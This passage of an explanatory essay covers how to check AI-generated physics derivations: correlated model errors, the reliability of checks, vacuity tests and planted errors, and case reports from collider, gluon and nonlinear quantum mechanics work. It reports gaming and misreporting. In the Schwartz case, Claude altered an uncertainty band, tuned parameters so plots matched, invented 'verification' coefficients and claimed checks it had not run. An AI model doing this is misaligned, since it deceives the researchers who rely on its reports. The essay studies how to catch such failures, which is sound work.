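One shared mistake was in a geometric test for whether three points lie on a line. A program can calculate the angle at one of the points and check whether it is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. That case is easy to overlook, like the lost solution $\theta=0$ for the bead on the hoop. The programmers missed it without copying from each other, and the specification wasn't at fault.

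Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language-model agents in place of students. Two or more of their 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from twelve models and also found that failures weren't independent. Programs from the same model were very similar, and mixing models helped only partly.

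Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes were marked as correct.

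Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option can be much more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against interpreting raw agreement rates without accounting for this. The cause matters less for a checker, because a mistake made by both the model and its checker goes undetected either way.

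Agreement was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Ron and colleagues found that voting helped, but they compared the vote with the average program rather than the best one, so the two results are compatible.

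None of these studies measured shared errors in symbolic checks of derivations. A derivation can go wrong in far more than three ways, so the same error should occur twice by chance less often. But some mistakes, such as losing a factor of 2, are much more common than others. Different models have also learned from many of the same textbooks, whose conventions conflict.

### How much a pass is worth

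An invented example shows how much the quality of the check matters. Suppose 10% of a model's steps are wrong and a check falsely rejects 5% of the correct ones. Compare a check that catches 80% of the wrong steps with one that catches 20%. For 1,000 steps, the results are:

| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong steps that pass | 20 | 80 |
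| All steps that pass | 875 | 935 |
| Wrong steps among those that pass | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In general, if a share $e$ of the steps is wrong and the check catches a share $d$ of the errors and falsely rejects a share $f$ of the correct steps, the share of wrong steps among those that pass is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Without any check, 10% of the steps would be wrong, and the weaker check barely lowers that share. Its pass rate is higher, at 93.5% compared with 87.5%, so it looks better in a report that gives only the pass rate. Of its 65 rejections, 45 are false alarms.

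The share of errors a check catches depends on the kinds of mistakes in the derivation. Suppose a check written by the model itself catches 90% of slips but only 10% of mistakes in setting up the problem. If a model makes 80 slips and 20 set-up mistakes, the check catches 74 of the 100 errors. If a better model makes 10 slips and the same 20 set-up mistakes, the check catches only 11 of the 30. Total errors fall from 100 to 30, but undetected errors fall only from 26 to 19.

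Correlation matters in the same way when someone adds a second check. Two checks that each miss 20 of 100 errors will together miss about 4 if their misses are independent, but all 20 if they miss the same ones.

### Fixed templates

A person can write the checking code once and let the model supply only the inputs. This template tests whether a proposed root solves an equation:

```python
>>> def check_root(lhs, x, root):
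...     verdict = lhs.subs(x, root).equals(0)
...     return {True: 'holds', False: 'fails', None: 'inconclusive'}[verdict]
...
>>> x = symbols('x')
>>> check_root(x**2 + g*x + w**2, x, -g/2 + sqrt(g**2 - w**2))
'fails'
```

With the template, the model can't loosen a tolerance, hide an exception or rewrite the comparison, and an undecided case doesn't count as a pass. But the model still supplies the equation, so the template can catch the mistake with $2\gamma$ only if the equation comes from the problem text independently of the derivation.

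Language models can help write the templates. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models draft small sets of Python checks and revise them using answers already labelled right or wrong, then kept the checks fixed. They used the F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match, to measure how well the checks' verdicts matched the labels. For competition mathematics, GPT-5.4's draft checks scored 50.1 on answers from a model not used in the revision, and the revised checks scored 74.8. Those answers were to the same problems used in the revision, so this doesn't show how well the checks would work on new problems.

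On another benchmark, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, revision raised GPT-5.4's score by 55 points on the answers used for the revision but brought no improvement on the other model's answers. A fixed checker therefore needs testing on work from the model it will check.

### A different translator

Another remedy is to have a different model write the claim from the problem and the written step. Ideally, the second model doesn't see the first model's code, so it can't copy from it.

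Hamdi and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with one model as coder and another as tester. The tester received the task description and a compiled program it could run, but not the source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could approve the final submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 75 when the roles were reversed.

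When each model wrote its programs alone and without running them, Astra got 70 of 85 right and Fable got 74. So Astra did clearly better with a separate tester, while Fable did almost no better. The researchers didn't test either model running and checking its own code, so Astra's gain may come from running code rather than from the second model.

In one run, the tester, Astra, did find an error that the coder, Fable, had missed. Fable's program reproduced a known exact solution to within about $10^{-11}$. Astra then moved every point on the object's boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in its code and corrected it. Many failed runs had relied too heavily on checks of general properties like this one, but here the check covered a case that the exact solution didn't.

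### Planted errors

One can also test the check by planting known mistakes in a correct derivation and counting how many it finds. For the oscillator, one might change a sign, drop the division by 4 or double the friction term. A check that starts from the derivation's own equation of motion will catch the first two but miss the doubled friction, so the planted errors need to include wrong premises as well as wrong algebra.

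The number of planted errors matters too. A check that catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of errors of that kind, at 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20}\approx0.05$.

Hamdi and colleagues used planted errors to compare how well 15 models write tests. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones chosen for it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests successful. Claude Fable 5.1, which was the best at writing programs, reached only 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna was third at writing tests, with 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its programs were correct. A model's skill at derivations may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of its checks.

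Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones because they are limited to those someone thought of. Copying mistakes that models have made helps with this problem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) does this for some of its test cases.

### Vacuity tests

Mei and Douglas check translations of mathematical statements into the proof assistant Lean. Among other tests, they replace the conclusion of a theorem with a meaningless one and see whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, usually because the assumptions contradict each other and so imply every statement.

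One theorem in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions concerns the zeros of a Fresnel integral. The library orders the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean translation required their real parts to increase, which is impossible. The proof still compiled, and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the translation. Only the vacuity test revealed the problem.

The same idea works for a SymPy check. One replaces the result under test with an unrelated symbol and runs the check again. Here `sum_check` is the test of the sum of the roots from above, and `root_check` substitutes a root into the equation:

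```python
>>> q = symbols('q')
>>> def sum_check(s):
...     return simplify((-g/2 + s) + (-g/2 - s) + g) == 0
...
>>> def root_check(s):
...     r = -g/2 + s
...     return simplify(r**2 + g*r + w**2) == 0
...
>>> sum_check(q), root_check(q)
(True, False)
```

`sum_check` accepts the meaningless symbol $q$, so it doesn't check the square root. The same test would have exposed the vacuous energy-conservation check in the section on translation. It can't detect a wrong premise, though: a check based on the equation with $2\gamma$ rejects $q$ but still accepts the wrong root.

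Mei and Douglas combined vacuity tests with numerical checks and language-model judges. They tested this method on 471 statements, mostly about special functions. Of the statements it accepted, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. The 2.3% and 8.6% in the invented example measure the same thing, but well over half of the 471 statements were wrong to begin with. The method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5, so it leaves people with many more cases to review.

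### Checks chosen before the derivation

If the model writes its checks before it starts the derivation, it can't copy them from its own result. For the damped oscillator, it could use the problem text to write checks that any root $r$ must satisfy $mr^2+br+k=0$ and that, for very strong friction, the mass must return to equilibrium at the rate $k/b$. A separate program then stores these checks where the model can't edit them and runs them on the final derivation.

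Running the checks on the final version of the code matters. In the finite-element study, 15 failed programs contained changes the model had made after its last test. Fourteen of them came from the simpler agent program, which required the model's latest run to finish without an error but didn't check that the model submitted the same code it had run.

Choosing the checks early doesn't help if the model has misread the problem. A model that misses that friction is proportional to $v^2$ rather than $v$ will write the check $mr^2+br+k=0$ whether it does so before or after the derivation. But a person can compare a few lines of checks with the problem text much faster than they can read the derivation. Checks on intermediate steps are harder to write in advance, because nobody knows yet which substitutions or approximations the derivation will use.

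## Case reports from research calculations

A case report follows a single research project. It can show that a mistake happens and how somebody found it, but not how often it happens. Researchers rarely write reports on projects that fail without attracting attention, and a report includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

The cases below come from collider physics, gluon scattering and nonlinear quantum mechanics. None of the physicists describes checking every step with a computer algebra system, so we can only judge from their descriptions whether such a check would have caught a given mistake.

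### A collider calculation with Claude

In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes two weeks in December 2025 in which he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. He limited himself to text prompts and didn't edit files. He could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini, but not his own. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. His account appeared on the website of Anthropic, Claude's developer.

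When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they can produce sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes how these particles are spread out, from 0 for two back-to-back jets to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. If only a quark, an antiquark and a gluon come out, $C$ can't exceed 3/4, its value when the three have equal energies and fly apart at 120°. The simplest prediction therefore drops abruptly to zero at $C=3/4$. The next order of the calculation contains $\ln^2(C-\frac34)$, which grows without limit as $C$ approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder and correct the prediction by resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from all orders.

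The calculation is based on a factorisation formula that splits the prediction into a hard function for the initial collision, a jet function for each of the three jets and a soft function for low-energy radiation. After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz then read it and found many mistakes.

| Mistake | How it came to light | Could computer algebra have found it? |
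|---|---|---|
| Factorisation formula taken from a different physical system | Schwartz, after hours of work | Not by checking the later steps, which followed from it |
| Formulas in the draft that differed from Claude's notes | Claude, when told to compare them | Yes, by subtracting one version from the other |
| Invented coefficients in a "verification" document | Schwartz | Yes, if a program expands the paper's formula itself |
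| Wrong effect of soft radiation on $C$ | Schwartz asked for a new derivation | Yes, by expanding the definition of $C$ |
| Oversimplified formula that passed a limit automatically | Hours of debugging | Not with that limit, which was vacuous |
| Leftover $\ln 4\pi$ | Schwartz, after three models had failed to resolve it | Only if the script states the right subtraction rule |
| Altered uncertainty band in a plot | Schwartz | No, but redrawing the plot with a fixed script would have exposed it |

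The most serious mistake was in the factorisation formula. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't spot the problem right away. The error was coherent, like the stray factor of 2 in the damped oscillator. Once Schwartz told Claude it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated everything that depended on it.

The mistake about soft radiation is easier to test. The draft asserted that a soft particle of energy $\omega$ changes $C$ in proportion to $\omega/Q$, where $Q$ is the total energy. The definition of $C$ can be written as

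$$C=\tfrac32\left(1-\operatorname{Tr}\Theta^2\right),$$

where $\Theta$ is a 3×3 matrix built from the particles' momenta, with trace 1. For three equal jets, its diagonal entries are ½ for each of the two directions in the plane of the jets and 0 for the direction perpendicular to it. A soft particle with momentum $k_x$ out of the plane adds $k_x^2/(\omega Q)$ to the perpendicular entry. The trace has to stay 1, so the other two entries together lose the same amount, and expanding $C$ gives

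$$\delta C=\frac{3k_x^2}{2\,\omega Q}.$$

A soft particle emitted within the plane therefore leaves $C$ unchanged at this order, but under the draft's formula $C$ changes. A dimensional check would miss this error because both expressions are dimensionless. SymPy can do the expansion, but someone must first think to check the assertion.

In the code, Claude replaced the resummed formula with the product of a fixed-order expression and a Sudakov factor, which suppresses the prediction near the shoulder. When that factor is 1, the product automatically equals the fixed-order expression. This limit is correct, but it doesn't show whether the product is the right formula for any other value of the factor.

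The $\ln4\pi$ comes from a convention for removing infinities. A typical integral, calculated in $4-2\varepsilon$ dimensions, contains

$$\Gamma(\varepsilon)\left(\frac{4\pi\mu^2}{Q^2}\right)^{\varepsilon}=\frac1\varepsilon-\gamma_E+\ln4\pi+\ln\frac{\mu^2}{Q^2}+\dots,$$

where $\mu$ is an arbitrary energy scale and $\gamma_E\approx0.577$. Minimal subtraction removes only $1/\varepsilon$. The more common modified version, MS-bar, also removes $\ln4\pi-\gamma_E$, which is about 1.95. A computer algebra system can expand the integral correctly for either convention, so a script that uses the wrong one will pass the wrong constant.

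Claude also altered its plots. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined three sources. Claude dropped one because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The correct final plot looks similar to the altered one, so inspecting the plot would not have been enough to find the problem.

### Checks that Schwartz had to request

Schwartz writes that Claude couldn't identify what to check, so he had to name the standard tests one by one. Claude could then run each in about five minutes, and each test revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

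One check was renormalisation-group invariance. The hard, jet and soft functions each depend on the arbitrary scale $\mu$, but a measurable result can't, so the dependence must cancel in the combined formula, up to the order of the calculation. Another check was the fixed-order limit, which involves expanding the resummed formula in powers of the coupling strength and comparing the first terms with an ordinary calculation.

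Computer algebra suits both tests, because they come down to comparing coefficients. The finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), contains a small example. With $x=C-\frac34$, the introduction gives the singular terms as

$$K\ln^2x+\left(B+2K\ln\tfrac83\right)\ln x,$$

where $K$ and $B$ stand for combinations of constants of the strong force. The summary of results gives them as $K\ln^2c+B\ln c$ with $c=\frac83x$. Inserting $\ln c=\ln x+\ln\frac83$ shows that the two agree up to a constant, which the paper leaves out in both places.

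The comparison with EVENT2, an established simulation program, should have provided more independent evidence, because EVENT2 doesn't use the factorisation formula. An early plot showed excellent agreement. Schwartz later discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match, so a matching plot was weak evidence until he had checked how Claude produced it.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's mistakes, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but found a few examples where all three had missed terms. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, and sometimes reported checks it hadn't carried out, so Schwartz repeated his requests until it found nothing new. In total, he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising 110 drafts.

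### A formula for gluon scattering

In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), people worked out the first cases, GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a general formula, and another model proved it. Two of the five authors work for OpenAI, which developed both models.

Gluons carry the strong force and have either plus or minus helicity, depending on how their spin points relative to their motion. A scattering amplitude gives the probability of a process. At tree level, the simplest approximation, the textbook argument is that the amplitude vanishes if only one gluon has minus helicity. This argument uses a choice of reference vectors that requires dividing by certain products of the gluons' momentum variables. Those products are zero in a special alignment called the half-collinear regime, so the argument fails there, which makes it another case of generic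 validity. The alignment doesn't occur for real momenta in ordinary spacetime, so the physicists work in a spacetime with two time dimensions.

In this regime, each gluon $i$ has a two-component vector, and the vectors sum to zero. Write $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ for the sign of the determinant formed from vectors $i$ and $j$. The human authors calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon result has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for a region in which one incoming gluon decays into the others. It then proposed

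$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

for any number $n$ of gluons, where $2\cdots m$ stands for the sum of vectors 2 to $m$. An internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem and produced a proof.

The physicists checked the formula by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion, a 1988 method that builds amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to summing all the Feynman diagrams. The recursion doesn't depend on the model's guess, and it covers every $n$ rather than only the first few cases. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the group spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations and writing the paper.

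They also tested the formula against known identities. One is the soft theorem, which says that as the energy of gluon $n$ goes to zero, the amplitude must become the one for $n-1$ gluons times

$$\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n,1}\right).$$

The last factor of the product has this form because the vectors sum to zero. A formula that was too large by a factor of two for every $n$ would also satisfy the soft theorem, but it would fail the recursion, which fixes the size of the amplitude.

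A symbolic or numerical check needs to know the region in which the formula applies. For four gluons, the general amplitude and GPT's simplified version are

$$\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}+\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac14\left(\mathrm{sg}_{12}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\right)\left(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41}\right).$$

For the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-3,-2)$, the first expression gives −1 and the second gives 0. These vectors sum to zero but lie outside the region, where some line through the origin must separate the first vector from all the others. A checker that sampled from all sets of vectors that sum to zero would therefore reject a correct step.

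Neither the paper nor the two accounts lists any errors that the checks found in the formula or the proof. The case shows how physicists can test a model's guess thoroughly, but not which mistakes the tests would miss. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* mentions one earlier failure, in spring 2025, when the group asked ChatGPT for a simpler expression and got nothing useful.

The physicists later gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the corresponding result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the textbook argument fails for the same reason as it did for gluons. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up the results took much of the time between the two papers. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity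 and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the general vanishing of these amplitudes and cites the exceptions rather than independently recalculating them.

### A dispute over nonlinear quantum mechanics

Hsu's case differs from the other two because physicists publicly disputed the central claim after a journal had accepted the paper. Nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, unlike the ordinary theory, allow the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a state changes, to depend on the state. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asks whether these versions can be compatible with relativity.

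In relativity, one can divide spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and predictions mustn't depend on the choice. Advancing the present moment slightly at a point $x$ and then at a distant point $y$ must therefore give the same state as doing so in the opposite order. Hsu derives a condition for this that contains commutators, which measure whether the order of two operators matters, and terms for how the Hamiltonian changes with the state.

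GPT-5 proposed this approach. Hsu's *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* describes how separate model instances generated and verified each step, with GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max doing calculations and looking for errors. Hsu writes that he checked all aspects of the paper himself. The paper's "two-bubble" check applies the two small advances in both orders and compares the results. This can confirm the algebra of the condition, but it can't show whether the condition distinguishes linear from nonlinear theories.

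Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Hsu's condition tests for nonlocality rather than nonlinearity. The condition accepts a nonlinear Hamiltonian whose terms each involve only one point in space, if operators at distant points commute. It rejects two nonlinear Hamiltonians that link different points, but Oppenheim points out that it would also reject linear Hamiltonians that link points in the same way.

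He illustrates what the condition misses with two particles whose spins always turn out opposite. Suppose the Hamiltonian of Bob's particle contains the term $\lambda\langle Z\rangle Z$, where $Z$ is its spin and $\langle Z\rangle$ is the average spin in the current state. This average is zero at first, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her distant particle and finds spin up, Bob's average becomes −1 and the term immediately becomes nonzero. The operators for Alice's and Bob's spins commute, so checking their commutator doesn't reveal the effect. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had published this objection to nonlinear quantum mechanics about 35 years earlier.

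Oppenheim objects to the premise that the condition answers the question. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he writes that he has no reason to doubt the mathematics. He also reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper, and recognised it only after explicit prompting.

Hsu claimed that nonlinear evolution also rules out the local Hamiltonian, because operators at distant points would stop commuting. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, finds the argument inconclusive and suspects that the operators still commute. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that they do, because the operators still transform unitarily even though the state changes nonlinearly, and a unitary transformation preserves their commutators.

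The critics disagree about whether the equation is compatible with relativity. Oppenheim argues that the local Hamiltonian violates relativity because it allows faster-than-light signals. Diósi accepts that nonlinearity destroys causality but argues that the equation still satisfies the relativistic requirement, and that a failure of causality doesn't imply otherwise. An algebra system can't settle this because they use different criteria for compatibility with relativity.

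Kajuri also cites a result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, who showed that evolution between arbitrary moments generally isn't unitary in more than two dimensions, even for a free field. He thinks this could undermine Hsu's starting equation. Hsu replied in the comments that the result concerns evolution between widely separated moments, while his condition concerns very small changes. Kajuri still thinks the condition could help rule out some nonlocal models.

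### Errors that algebra finds and errors that experts find

Some mistakes remain in these papers that a computer algebra system could find. In the version of Schwartz's paper dated 7 January 2026, one formula writes $C$ as a sum over pairs of particles. It amounts to

$$C=\tfrac32\sum_{i<j}f_i\,f_j\sin^2\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between particles $i$ and $j$, and $f_i$ is the size of particle $i$'s momentum as a fraction of the total for all particles. For three equal jets at 120°, each of the three pairs contributes $\frac19\cdot\frac34=\frac1{12}$, so the formula gives 3/8 instead of 3/4. With each pair counted once, the prefactor should be 3. The paper's formula for three particles has the correct normalisation, so the slip doesn't affect the position of the shoulder.

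The same version derives the maximum of $C$ by differentiating only the numerator of a fraction, although the denominator also depends on the variables. The result is still correct, so checking the derivative would reveal the error but substituting the final answer would not. The text also places the jets in the $xz$-plane, but the momenta on the next lines lie in the $yz$-plane. The momenta sum to zero in either plane, so testing momentum conservation doesn't reveal the mismatch.

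Hsu's paper has the wrong overall sign in two places. In the two-bubble check, the difference between the two orders should begin with $-\epsilon^2/\hbar^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the small advances, but the paper has $+\epsilon^2/\hbar^2$. The earlier derivation of the condition has a minus sign that should be a plus. Neither error changes the condition, which requires the whole expression to be zero. A step check would flag both lines but still pass the condition that Oppenheim criticises.

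Oppenheim's critique also contains a slip. It gives a coefficient of $\lambda/2$ for the effect of Alice's measurement on Bob's Hamiltonian, but direct calculation gives $-\lambda/(2\sqrt2)$, or $-\lambda/\sqrt2$ if one normalises the average after the measurement. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which requires only a nonzero coefficient.

The experts found fewer mistakes of this kind, but the ones they found mattered more. Schwartz's correction of the jet function changed the central formula of his paper, and Oppenheim's and Diósi's objections concern whether Hsu's main conclusion is true.

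One of Diósi's criticisms concerns the order of the factors in a formula. Hsu evolves an operator as $U^\dagger OU$, while Diósi calls this order mistaken and uses $UOU^\dagger$. $U^\dagger OU$ is the usual form in the Heisenberg picture, a convention in which operators change with time and states don't. But Hsu's main equation also makes the state change with time. SymPy could show that the two orders give different results, but not which one belongs in the calculation.
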